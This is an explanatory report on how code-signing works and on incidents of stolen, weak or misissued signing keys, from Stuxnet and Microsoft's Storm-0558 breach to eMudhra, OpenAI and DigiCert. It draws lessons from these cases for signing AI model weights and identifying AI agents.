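# Stolen code-signing keys and what they show about protecting AI model weights and identifying AI agents

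## Background: signatures, certificates, revocation and attestation

Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that a computer receiving it can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. Phones, laptops and servers run this check on apps, drivers and updates. The signer creates each signature with a secret number called the signing key. Anyone who gets hold of the key can make signatures that pass the check, and thieves have stolen such keys from the companies that owned them. AI developers now also sign the files that make up a trained model, and there are proposals to use signing to identify AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on someone's behalf. The history of stolen signing keys is some guide to what these newer schemes can deliver.

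### A signature worked by hand

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, the hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the federal rules for signatures. Its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires that nobody be able to find a file that produces a hash picked in advance, or two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one should take more computing power than anyone has. The hash can then stand in for a file of any size.

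Signature keys come in pairs. The owner makes signatures with the private key, also called the signing key, and keeps it secret. The owner can give anyone the matching public key to check those signatures.

RSA is one of the three signature methods approved in that 2023 standard, and with small numbers its arithmetic can be done by hand. In this example, the public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7. The file is three bytes, 12, 7 and 20, and the toy hash h is the remainder when their sum is divided by 33.

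- Hash: 12 + 7 + 20 = 39, so h = 39 mod 33 = 6.
- Sign: s = h^d mod n = 6^7 mod 33 = 30. The publisher sends out the file together with the signature, 30.
- Check: the recipient computes s^e mod n = 30^3 mod 33 = 6, hashes the file, also gets 6, and accepts.

Suppose somebody changes the second byte from 7 to 8. The file's hash becomes 7, but the signature still works out to 6, so the recipient rejects the file. The tamperer would need to replace the signature with 28, which requires the private key to calculate.

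The toy is insecure in two instructive ways. Swapping the 12 and the 7 leaves the sum alone, so the old signature would pass on an altered file, which is why a real hash function has to make such collisions infeasible to find. And anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11, from which the private key follows in a line of algebra. Real keys use an n too large for anyone to factor. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate issuers and software makers, sets the rules for publicly trusted code signing, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) call for at least 3,072 bits, a number of about 925 decimal digits. (Real RSA also pads the hash before signing it, a step the toy leaves out.)

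### From a key to a name

A successful signature check ties a file to a key, but doesn't show who holds the key. NIST points out that anyone can generate a working key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To identify the key's holder, the recipient needs a certificate, a signed statement that binds a public key to a named person, company or workload for a set period. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate.

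The recipient now needs the CA's public key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's standard for certificates, describes the usual solution. A computer starts with a few CA public keys that it trusts and verifies the others through a chain of certificates. The root CA is at the top of the chain, and its certificate comes with the operating system or browser. The root signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, which signs certificates for software publishers.

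The recipient's computer follows the chain in the other direction. It uses the public key in the publisher's certificate to check the file's signature, then the intermediate's public key to check the publisher's certificate, then the root key it already holds to check the intermediate's certificate. It should also check that each certificate is in date, permits this use and has not been revoked.

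Roots generally use intermediates to sign publishers' certificates because the extra layer makes it possible to recover from a theft, as Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*. If someone steals an intermediate's key, the root can revoke that intermediate and certify a new one. If someone steals the key of a root that a device can never replace, the device cannot recover. The CA/Browser Forum therefore allows a root key to sign little beyond CA certificates and some housekeeping records, and requires an authorised person to give a direct command each time a root issues a certificate.

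Under the Forum's rules, a code-signing certificate identifies a publisher rather than a particular piece of software, so anyone who steals the key can sign anything in the publisher's name. The rules cover only certificates that chain up to a publicly trusted root. A company that runs its own CA for internal purposes, as an AI developer might for its own models, has to set its own standard.

### Keeping the key in hardware

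Someone who breaks into a computer can copy a signing key stored there as an ordinary file. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and does the signing itself. Software sends it a hash and receives a signature, and the key stays inside the device. Since June 2023 the CA/Browser Forum has required this kind of hardware for every new publicly trusted code-signing certificate. Before then, a publisher with an ordinary certificate could keep the key on an uncertified USB stick or memory card if it promised to keep that device separate from the signing computer between sessions.

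The CA must confirm that the key is in such a device, and the Forum accepts evidence of varying strength. The strongest is a statement signed with the device manufacturer's certificate, showing that the key was generated inside the hardware and cannot be exported. The weakest is an audit report, which may come from the publisher's own staff.

An HSM protects the key from being copied, but it cannot check whether the code it signs is malicious. An intruder who takes over the build system, or the login of an employee authorized to request signatures, can get malicious code signed without removing the key from the HSM. Cooper and colleagues list this as a separate threat from key theft, and recommend that two people approve each signing and that someone regularly read the logs.

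### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

Every certificate expires. In March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum lifetime of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft.

Software tends to outlive its publisher's certificate, and users would be annoyed if their programs stopped working the day the certificate expired. Trusted timestamps solve this problem. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a protocol in which the publisher sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the combination and sends it back. Anyone can later confirm that the signature existed by that time, while the certificate was still valid. The authority sees only the hash and checks only its length. A timestamp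 is therefore evidence of when someone made a signature but not of who made it, and a thief with the key can get one too.

Revocation is an announcement, before the expiry date, that people should stop trusting a certificate. The most pressing reason to revoke a certificate is that someone else has its private key. The CA/Browser Forum requires a CA to revoke within 24 hours of getting evidence of this, though the CA may wait longer if a software maker requests a delay because immediate revocation would do wide damage.

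A computer can find out whether a certificate has been revoked in two ways. It can download and search a certificate revocation list, which is a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Because the list is signed, it can come from any server, even an untrusted one. But a computer may rely on its current copy until the next one is due, so it can miss recent revocations. For code-signing certificates, the Forum asks for a new list only every seven days. The computer can also ask about a single certificate online, using the protocol in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Galperin and Adams, 2013). According to Cooper, an online answer reflects a revocation as soon as the CA accepts the report. The Forum, however, makes the online service optional, asks for updates at least every four days, and lets an answer remain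 valid for up to ten days.

A timestamped signature remains valid after its certificate is revoked if the timestamp is earlier than the revocation date. Suppose someone copies a publisher's key on 1 June, uses it to sign and timestamp malware on 10 June, and the publisher discovers the theft on 1 August. If the CA dates the revocation 1 August, the malware's signature remains valid. If the CA dates it 1 June, the malware's signature fails and genuine releases from before June remain valid, but the publisher has to sign its June and July releases again with a new key. The CA/Browser Forum recommends using the earliest date of suspected compromise. Choosing that date depends on someone knowing when the theft happened. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found wrongly dated revocations that left signed malware valid.

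Revocation of a stolen key starts only after someone notices the theft. A transparency log makes that more likely. It is a public record of signatures or certificates that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, so a key's owner can watch it for entries they did not make.

### Model weights and the four properties

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, stored in files. To run the model, a program converts the user's input into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. The program is much smaller than the weights, and free versions exist for many model designs. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model if they have a suitable program and enough computing power. The copy will respond as the original does, and the developer may never find out about it.

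Weights are also much harder to lock away than keys. A key that is a 3,072-bit number takes up 384 bytes, and a hardware security module (HSM) can sign with it without releasing it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and have to be loaded into the memory of the machines that run the model.

Anyone protecting such files might want four different things, which discussions of "secure" or "verified" models easily run together:

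- *Integrity*: nobody has changed the file since a given moment.
- *Authenticity*: the file comes from the holder of a particular key.
- *Confidentiality*: outsiders cannot read the file.
- *Good behaviour*: the file, when run, does what its users want and nothing harmful.

A signature addresses only integrity and authenticity. It encrypts nothing, and one of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* explicitly excludes confidentiality. Signed weights are as readable as unsigned ones, and a stolen copy carries the same valid signature as the original. A developer can also sign a model with a serious flaw, knowingly or not, and the signature will still verify. Cooper and colleagues want organisations to review code before signing it. Where they do, the signature gives some evidence of quality, but the recipient is relying on the organisation's diligence, which verifying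 the signature cannot confirm.

Checking a signature identifies the key that made it, which establishes authenticity only while the key's rightful owner alone controls it. NIST's definitions usually add non-repudiation, meaning that signers cannot later deny their signatures. Non-repudiation also fails once an owner can plausibly claim that somebody stole the key.

### Provenance and attestation

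Three newer kinds of signed statement cover more than the file itself. All three still depend on keeping signing keys safe.

Build provenance is a signed record of which build system made a file, from which source and by which steps. A recipient can use it to catch a file that has the publisher's signature but did not come from its normal build process. For a model, the equivalent record would cover the training code, the data and the starting weights.

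Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by a key inside a chip, about which hardware and software are running. A simple case is the manufacturer's proof that a signing key is stored in an HSM. More ambitious versions cover a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. A developer could require such a statement before releasing weights to a rented machine.

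Agent provenance is evidence of who operates an AI agent, which software and model it runs, and on whose authority it acts. A shop or bank dealing with an agent might want to know all three, and each needs separate proof. For example, a certificate can establish the operator's name without showing which model the agent runs or on whose authority it acts.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Most of what outsiders know about stolen signing keys comes from incident reports by the victims or the security firms that investigated. These reports are the best evidence of what real attackers do and what cleanup involves, but they cover only thefts that someone noticed and disclosed, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to disclose little. Thefts are often discovered when malware turns up with a respectable company's signature on it, so the record probably leans towards thieves who used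 their keys widely and carelessly. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and doesn't show how often keys are stolen. The record is likely to be even less complete for model weights, because a thief can run a stolen model in private and leave nothing for outsiders to find. A lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

Measurement studies analyze certificates and signed files in bulk. They can detect failures that no victim reported and measure how long revocation takes. Their samples are limited because researchers generally see a code-signing certificate only when a file signed with it turns up in a collection. Kim and colleagues combined seven datasets, including the largest collection of code-signing certificates then assembled, and still described the system as too closed to evaluate easily. Such findings also become outdated. Those of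 Kim and colleagues date from 2018, before the hardware rule of 2023 and before the CA/Browser Forum tightened its revocation rules in 2024.

Specifications describe what should happen, and they are most useful for showing what a scheme does not attempt. They are poor evidence of whether practice matches them, and they tend to be optimistic. NIST warns in its own standard that conformance does not make a particular implementation, or the larger system around it, secure. The parties that have to comply with the rules often write them too, as certificate authorities do in the CA/Browser Forum.

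In a laboratory attack, researchers try to break a particular product under conditions they choose, sometimes after opening the device. One success refutes a claim that something is impossible. It is much weaker evidence about how often criminals or governments do the same, since they may lack the access or have an easier way in, and the manufacturer may since have fixed the fault. Researchers also seldom publish failed attacks, so the literature makes products look more fragile than it would if every attempt were reported. But a product may have no published attacks simply because nobody has tried very hard to break it.

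## Incident reports: signing keys that were stolen, leaked or badly made

### Stuxnet and the two chip makers

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, made stolen signing keys famous in 2010. The worm installed drivers, the low-level programs that Windows loads to work with hardware. The attackers had signed these with a key stolen from Realtek, a Taiwanese company whose chips and own drivers are in many PCs, so anyone who inspected the files would have found a valid signature from a familiar supplier.

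The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key on 25 January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June. Verisign, the CA that had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day, the security company ESET found a related driver with a valid signature from JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

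The attackers could use each key to sign any Windows program in its owner's name, and revoking Realtek's certificate left JMicron's valid. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got either key. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led some analysts to suspect a physical break-in. Malware that copies key files from developers' computers would explain the thefts just as well.

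### Microsoft's consumer signing key

Some signing keys protect accounts rather than software. When someone logs in to an email service, the login system issues an authentication token, a signed statement that they have proved who they are. The mail server checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. Whoever holds the login system's signing key can therefore make a token for any user and read that user's mail.

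A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this to Microsoft's own customers in May and June 2023. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry members that reviewed major incidents. The Board questioned Microsoft at length and describes the group as Chinese-affiliated spies. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Microsoft's Compromised Private Key* (Ristić, 2023) reports that Microsoft's first disclosure put the number of organisations at 25.

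Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its system for business accounts replaced signing keys automatically, but the older system for consumer accounts relied on staff to replace them by hand, and they rarely did. After a major outage linked to one of these manual replacements, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether in 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. Microsoft's servers therefore still accepted the stolen key when Storm-0558 used it, about seven years after it was created.

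The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Customers had asked for a single place where software could look up Microsoft's public keys, so Microsoft published the consumer and business keys together. Software that used the combined list had to check that a token's signing key belonged to the right system for the account. Microsoft had not adequately updated the toolkits that it and its partners used to build such software, and its business email service accepted either kind of key. A consumer key could therefore open essentially any mailbox on the service, anywhere in the world. The signatures on the forged tokens were mathematically valid, but the mail servers wrongly accepted a consumer key's signature as authorisation to open business mailboxes.

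The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff saw odd access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log of opened mailbox items that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to work out that the intruders were making their own tokens.

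The earliest misuse that Microsoft found dates from the middle of May, about a month before the State Department noticed. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. The Board's dates for the fix are slightly inconsistent. It says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June but did not discover the key's role until 26 June, and that it cleared stored credentials from its systems by 27 June. The fix was quick on any of those dates, and it seems to have worked, since Storm-0558 went back to phishing almost at once. Microsoft ran both the login system that signed tokens and the mail servers that checked them, so it could stop trusting the key everywhere without waiting for customers to update.

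Nobody has explained how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key as it was being created and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it published a post saying the most probable route was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails. In November it told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

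Microsoft knew of an earlier break-in by the same group, Storm-0558, which was inside its corporate network between April and August 2021. The group used the account of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition and whose computer it had probably compromised before the deal. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but gave the Board no specific evidence. If the group took the key then, it may have held it for about two years before anyone noticed. Retiring the key on schedule in March 2021 would have made it useless by 2023, although the group might have found its replacement while inside the network. The Board could not rule out that the group took other keys.

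### eMudhra's one-byte keys

Storm-0558 had to obtain a secret, but in October 2026 eight CA keys turned out to be so weak that anyone could work them out from public certificates. The keys belonged to eMudhra, an Indian CA whose root certificates came with the major browsers. Six were for intermediate CAs for websites, and anyone who had one of them could issue a certificate for any website. The other two were for intermediate CAs for code signing, and could be used to certify anyone as any software publisher.

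eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025 at a key ceremony, the scripted procedure by which a CA generates its most important keys. The most detailed account is in The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026), which draws on the incident report that eMudhra posted to Mozilla's bug tracker. The company generated 16 CA keys that day in HSMs, eight for the signature method ECDSA and eight for RSA. It planned to move them to HSMs of another make at its American and European sites. Some customers wanted the keys kept in their own region, as Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, explains. HSMs from different manufacturers exchange keys only with difficulty, so eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script to encrypt each key for transport and decrypt it on arrival.

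Staff switched off the federally approved security mode of the hardware security module (HSM), as an authorised exception, and rehearsed the transfer at the ceremony. After the rehearsal, the script read each private key into the ceremony computer's memory and rebuilt the key from that copy. For the ECDSA keys, one line of the script kept only the first byte. The HSM then held both the strong original and a one-byte copy of each of these keys, under nearly identical labels. Staff picked the weak copies by mistake and sent them for certification.

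An ECDSA private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by *d*. Here *d* should have been chosen from roughly 2^384 numbers, which would have made it infeasible to recover from the public key. A one-byte *d* has at most 255 usable values, so anyone can try them all. The Hacker News recovered all eight keys from the public certificates and found that they ranged from 4 to 237. A properly random key of this type has about a 1 in 2^376 chance of being below 256.

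None of the routine checks tested for this. A signature made with the private key 4 passes verification like any other, because verification tests only whether the signature matches the public key. The certificates passed linting, an automatic check for formatting errors, and eMudhra's CA operations passed two annual audit cycles. The company says that it used certified HSMs and that they worked correctly. That seems to be true, but the HSMs could guarantee little once a script had taken the keys out and put different ones back.

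### Two missed chances

The mix-up became visible within weeks. On 3 June 2025 Sectigo, a larger CA that had also certified the eight keys, emailed eMudhra to warn that the revocation lists of six of its CAs had invalid signatures. That email went into quarantine, according to a report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), and Sectigo raised the matter publicly two days later. eMudhra's own report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025) said it had signed the lists with the wrong private key. The company then signed them again with the weak keys, which were the ones that matched the certificates. This removed the invalid signatures, which had been evidence that the HSM held two different keys where there should have been one.

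In November 2025, Hanno Böck, who develops a tool called badkeys for finding insecure public keys, came close to discovering one of eMudhra's private keys. He recalls in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026) that another developer suggested checking for elliptic-curve keys with very small private values. Böck wrote a script that generated such keys with values up to 16, so one of eMudhra's private keys was already on his laptop. He also had a collection of all current CA certificates that he regularly scanned, but he never checked it against the generated keys. To his knowledge, nothing like the eMudhra case, a full compromise of private keys able to issue trusted website certificates, had happened before.

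An independent researcher known as Wayne found the keys and reported them on 17 October 2026, 535 days after the ceremony. eMudhra says he reportedly used AI-assisted tools. Wayne proved he had the keys by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight, and Jackson (2026) published the signatures in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* for anyone to check.

### Blocking the eight CAs

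Google's Chrome team received the report at 18:05 UTC, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). By 19:45 it had blocked the six website CAs, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Mozilla heard about the compromise at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's public statement. Both browsers fetch their own lists of blocked certificates in the background, so users did not have to update or restart anything. Chrome's list identified the public keys rather than individual certificates, so it also blocked the duplicates certified by Sectigo.

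eMudhra revoked the eight CAs the next day, within 14 hours of confirming the problem by its own count. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Much other software never checks for revocation, Jackson warned, and needed an update before it would reject the certificates. That included tools that programmers use to connect to websites, such as the Go and Python libraries, and the copy of the download program curl that comes with macOS. On 20 October fixes for some of these were still pending. Mozilla also removed the root above the weak CAs from its list of trusted certificates, because many other products borrow that list without receiving Firefox's blocks. It accepted that some websites would stop working for those products' users until they got new certificates.

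For websites, there was good evidence about whether misuse had occurred. Chrome and several other browsers reject a website certificate by default unless it appears in a public transparency log. Before its block, the Chrome team found no certificates from any of the six website CAs in these logs. A forger could still have used an unlogged certificate against software that does not require logging.

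Chrome did not need to block the two code-signing CAs, The Hacker News explained, because Chrome does not accept website certificates from a CA restricted to code signing. The risk was to operating systems and other software that check who published a program, which Chrome's quick response did not protect. Publicly trusted code signing also has no logging requirement equivalent to the one for website certificates. eMudhra said that none of the eight CAs had ever issued a certificate, but that covers only eMudhra's own use of the keys, since someone forging certificates on another computer would have left no record at the company.

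### Eight more CAs and a disputed reason code

On 19 October eMudhra wrote on the bug tracker that its eight RSA CAs from the same ceremony had taken a different path through the script and were unaffected. In November it reported that the RSA keys had gone through the same read-back step after all. The script had not shortened those keys, and their signatures still matched their certificates. But it had put parts of the private keys into the memory of an ordinary program on the ceremony computer. eMudhra could not reliably tell from that computer's logs what had happened to them, so it could not prove that it had followed its own rules for moving keys in and out of an HSM.

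The company revoked these eight CAs in early November. Six were for websites and two were for code signing. In May, eMudhra had put four of the eight into production. It listed 195 certificates that the eight had issued, including 29 for its own domains and two from a code-signing CA.

A revocation entry can carry a reason code. eMudhra had marked the first eight as a CA compromise, but it marked these eight as "cessation of operation", and participants in the bug thread asked why it had not used the code for key compromise. Under the certificate standard, the cessation code is for certificates that are no longer needed and whose keys are not under suspicion. eMudhra had some grounds for using it. Nothing showed that anyone had copied the RSA keys, and the company had announced on 22 October, in eMudhra (2026), *eMudhra to Exit global SSL/TLS Certificate Business*, that it would leave the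 website certificate business. But that exit explains the code better for the six website CAs than for the two code-signing CAs, and by the company's own account it revoked all eight because it could not vouch for how it had handled the keys. A compromise code would have prompted anyone holding software signed under those CAs to ask which older signatures they could still trust.

The cleanup also affected website owners who had done nothing wrong. eMudhra's *Statement on Recent Certificate Security Incident* (2026) reports roughly 30,800 certificates under the affected hierarchies, all belonging to one group of customers in the United States. Two duplicates of Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the main public thread on the case, suggest wider trouble, because users reported in them that Indian government websites would not load. Chrome and Firefox decided to accept no new certificates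 from eMudhra's older root after 16 November, and Apple planned to drop that root entirely on 30 November. eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG to review what had happened.

### OpenAI's signing workflow and the Axios attack

OpenAI had to deal with the possible theft of its signing keys twice in 2026. The keys signed its apps, including the ChatGPT desktop program and the coding tool Codex, so a thief could have used them to make malware look like a genuine OpenAI release. Neither case involved model weights, as far as OpenAI has disclosed.

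On 31 March attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a free software library that many developers use. An automated workflow that OpenAI used in signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran this version. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and its key, and to the credentials OpenAI used for notarization, in which a developer submits a signed Mac app to Apple to be scanned for malware. By default, macOS blocks downloaded apps that have not passed this check.

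According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malicious code probably did not get the key, partly because of when it ran and when the workflow loaded the key. OpenAI treated the key as stolen anyway. It traced the exposure to the workflow's settings, which identified one component by a movable label rather than by the fingerprint of an exact version, and set no waiting period for newly published packages.

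OpenAI hired an outside forensics company, signed new versions of its apps with a new certificate and reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate. It found no unexpected notarizations and no sign that anyone had altered its published software. It announced this on 10 April and scheduled the old certificate's revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

### A second exposure through TanStack

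On 13 May, five days after that planned revocation date, OpenAI disclosed another exposure. Attackers had published malicious versions of TanStack, another widely used library, through the project's own release process, and the malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and copied a limited amount of credential material from them.

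The repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and the company listed its keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. It did not say whether the signing keys were among the credentials the intruders copied. It is unclear how the Windows keys were exposed, since the CA/Browser Forum's hardware rule should keep a recently certified Windows signing key out of any repository. OpenAI did not explain this, but the repositories may have held credentials for requesting signatures from an HSM, which would still let an intruder sign malware.

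After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun installing protections against this kind of attack, including the delay on new packages that the signing workflow had lacked, but the two computers had not yet received them. OpenAI again found no misuse of its keys, replaced its certificates and re-signed its apps. It set 12 June as the date to fully revoke the old Mac certificate, and Mac users had to update for the second time in about two months.

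### Whether OpenAI should have revoked at once

OpenAI gave much the same reasons for waiting both times. It had arranged for Apple to refuse new notarizations under the old certificates, so macOS would by default block a fake app signed with a stolen key. Revoking the certificates could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine apps. Waiting about a month would let people update through the apps themselves. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificates sooner if it or its partners saw any misuse.

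The CA/Browser Forum's usual 24-hour deadline for revoking a compromised certificate is much stricter. It does not bind OpenAI's Mac certificate, because Apple issues Mac signing certificates under its own system. But the reasoning behind the deadline still applies, since nobody knows when a thief will use a key, and a public warning also tells the thief that time is short. CAs treat even brief delays as failures. A timeline on Mozilla Bugzilla (2024) shows that eMudhra's certificate staff logged an internal incident because they had put off revoking four website certificates while trying to reach the customer. Staff revoked the certificates 14 minutes after the customer answered.

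Blocking notarization also leaves a gap that revocation would narrow. Users can override the macOS warning, as OpenAI acknowledged, and criminals who distribute fake apps often include instructions for doing so. Revoking early may also have been less disruptive than OpenAI implied. OpenAI said revocation affects new downloads and first launches, and when it made the April announcement, the downloads on its website were already signed with the new certificate. It warned that older installed versions "may not be functional" after the deadline, but did not say how many people immediate revocation would have cut off.

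The delay after Axios still looks reasonable, because OpenAI had specific reasons to think the key had not left the workflow and could check Apple's records for notarized malware. The same delay was harder to justify in May, when intruders had certainly copied credentials and the affected keys included ones for Windows, where Apple's notarization offers no protection. OpenAI told Windows users they did not need to do anything and gave no date for revoking the Windows certificate.

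### What the cases have in common

| Case | Earliest known misuse or exposure | Who noticed | Time until noticed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (Realtek key) | 25 January 2010 | An antivirus company | 143 days | CA revoked the certificate 29 days later |
| Microsoft | 15 May 2023 | A customer | 31 days | Microsoft invalidated the key within about 12 days |
| eMudhra (first eight CAs) | 30 April 2025 | An independent researcher | 535 days | Chrome blocked the website CAs 100 minutes after the report |
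| OpenAI, Axios | 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | At most 10 days | Notarization blocked by 10 April, revocation planned for 8 May |
| OpenAI, TanStack | Not published | OpenAI | Not published | Notarization blocked by 13 May, revocation planned for 12 June |

Nobody in these cases had to break a sound signature method. The eMudhra keys were easy to guess only because a script had weakened them. Where the cause is known, the problem began with routine work around the key: a postponed replacement, a rehearsal of a transfer, an automated build that ran other people's code. Verifying signatures would not have exposed most of these faults, because a stolen or weak key still produces valid signatures. The exception was the invalid signatures on eMudhra's revocation lists, which pointed to the duplicate keys 16 months before Wayne's report.

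Outsiders found the problem in the three cases that went unnoticed longest. The State Department was able to because it had a detailed log of its own mailboxes, and Wayne because CA certificates are public. The owner of a code-signing key has less evidence to check. If a thief signs a program and sends it to a handful of targets, the owner and the CA may never see it. The same would be true if a thief signed model files with a stolen key.

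How fast a bad key stopped working depended largely on who controlled the software that checked it. Microsoft controlled the servers that accepted its tokens, and Google could change what Chrome trusted on hundreds of millions of devices in one step. Software with its own copy of the trusted roots took days longer to respond in the eMudhra case. An AI developer that runs its models only on its own servers could replace a signing key about as easily as Microsoft did, but one that publishes signed weights for download would depend on other people to stop accepting the old key.

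Incident reports leave large gaps even when investigators have ample access. Nobody has established how the attackers got the keys used by Stuxnet and Storm-0558, so nobody can tell which precaution would have prevented those thefts. Early explanations also proved unreliable. Microsoft withdrew its theory that the Storm-0558 key leaked through a crash dump, and eMudhra retracted its assurance about the RSA keys. Google first attributed the weak ECDSA keys to poor randomness, but eMudhra later reported that a script had truncated strong keys.

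A finding of no misuse depends on how complete the records are. OpenAI could review every notarization under its certificates, but that review would not reveal malware that a thief had signed and never submitted to Apple. For eMudhra's website CAs, the transparency logs rule out the forgeries that would have mattered most to browser users, but there is no comparable record for its two weak code-signing CAs. For nearly 18 months, anyone could have worked out the keys of those two CAs.

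## Incident reports: valid signatures obtained without stealing the key

In three incidents that came to light in spring 2026, malware carried valid signatures although nobody had copied a publisher's signing key. In one, attackers collected certificates that a CA had approved for other companies. In another, a criminal service passed identity checks under false names and sold signatures. In the third, an attacker ran code inside the automated system that built and signed a publisher's releases.

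### DigiCert's undelivered certificates

On 2 April 2026 someone posing as a customer opened a chat with the support team at DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, and sent malware disguised as a screenshot. DigiCert's defences blocked four attempts, according to SANS, a security training organisation, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert found that infection within a day. The attackers infected a second computer two days after the first, and DigiCert did not discover this until 14 April. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) notes that DigiCert first reported that the security software on the second computer was missing or faulty, then corrected this to say that nobody had installed or configured it.

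Neither computer could issue certificates, but support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer saw it, including initialization codes for orders that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. A customer uses such a code to set up the hardware token that will hold a new signing key. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes DigiCert as saying that anyone with the code for an approved order could obtain the certificate. The attackers could therefore wait for real companies to pass the identity checks and then collect those companies' certificates.

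These were Extended Validation certificates, for which a CA checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly than usual. The affected customers included the computer makers Lenovo, Shuttle and Palit, according to heise online's *After malware attack*. DigiCert identified those customers correctly, as far as anyone has reported, but then let somebody else collect the certificates they had ordered.

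A CA normally has no copy of its customers' private keys, as the security company Airlock Digital points out in *When Certificate Trust Fails*, so an intruder in the CA's systems cannot steal one there. The DigiCert attackers instead got new keys certified in the victims' names, and any keys the victims already used were not stolen. The CA/Browser Forum's hardware rule could not have prevented this, because a criminal can own a secure device too.

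### How many certificates, and who found them

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attackers. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked the remaining 33 because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering it and had finished by 17 April. The news site heise online counted 61 certificates on the published list, from organisations in 13 countries.

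It dated the revocations to the day of issue, so that even a signature timestamped in the first hour would fail on a computer that checks for revocation. That was clearly right for the 27 certificates, because the companies named in them had never had them and so had no genuine releases to protect. The choice was harder for the other 33, because any customer who did control one of those certificates would have had to sign its software again.

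The 24-hour figure covers only the time after discovery, and DigiCert needed help with the discovery. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel had followed the same malware for years. The criminals behind it regularly signed their files to avoid SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about unfamiliar downloads. Walton (2026), in *Introducing CylindricalCanine*, recalls noticing that they had started using DigiCert certificates, some in the names of companies that had held DigiCert certificates before. He and his colleagues reported it. DigiCert called itself lucky that a researcher had persisted with its support team, because this helped it find the second infected computer.

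Expel's counts are larger than DigiCert's because they cover more than this break-in. *Reading the certificate leaves* (Walton, 2026) reports that by August a public database listed 77 certificates that criminals had used since 2024 to sign this malware family. The count for the wider group behind it, which researchers call GoldenEyeDog, was 115 certificates, used on 2,616 files. Walton believes the group usually buys its certificates from a criminal reseller, or is the reseller. The reseller gets genuine certificates by impersonating companies, and in some cases sent the same documents to more than one CA. The same source also appears to supply Russian criminals.

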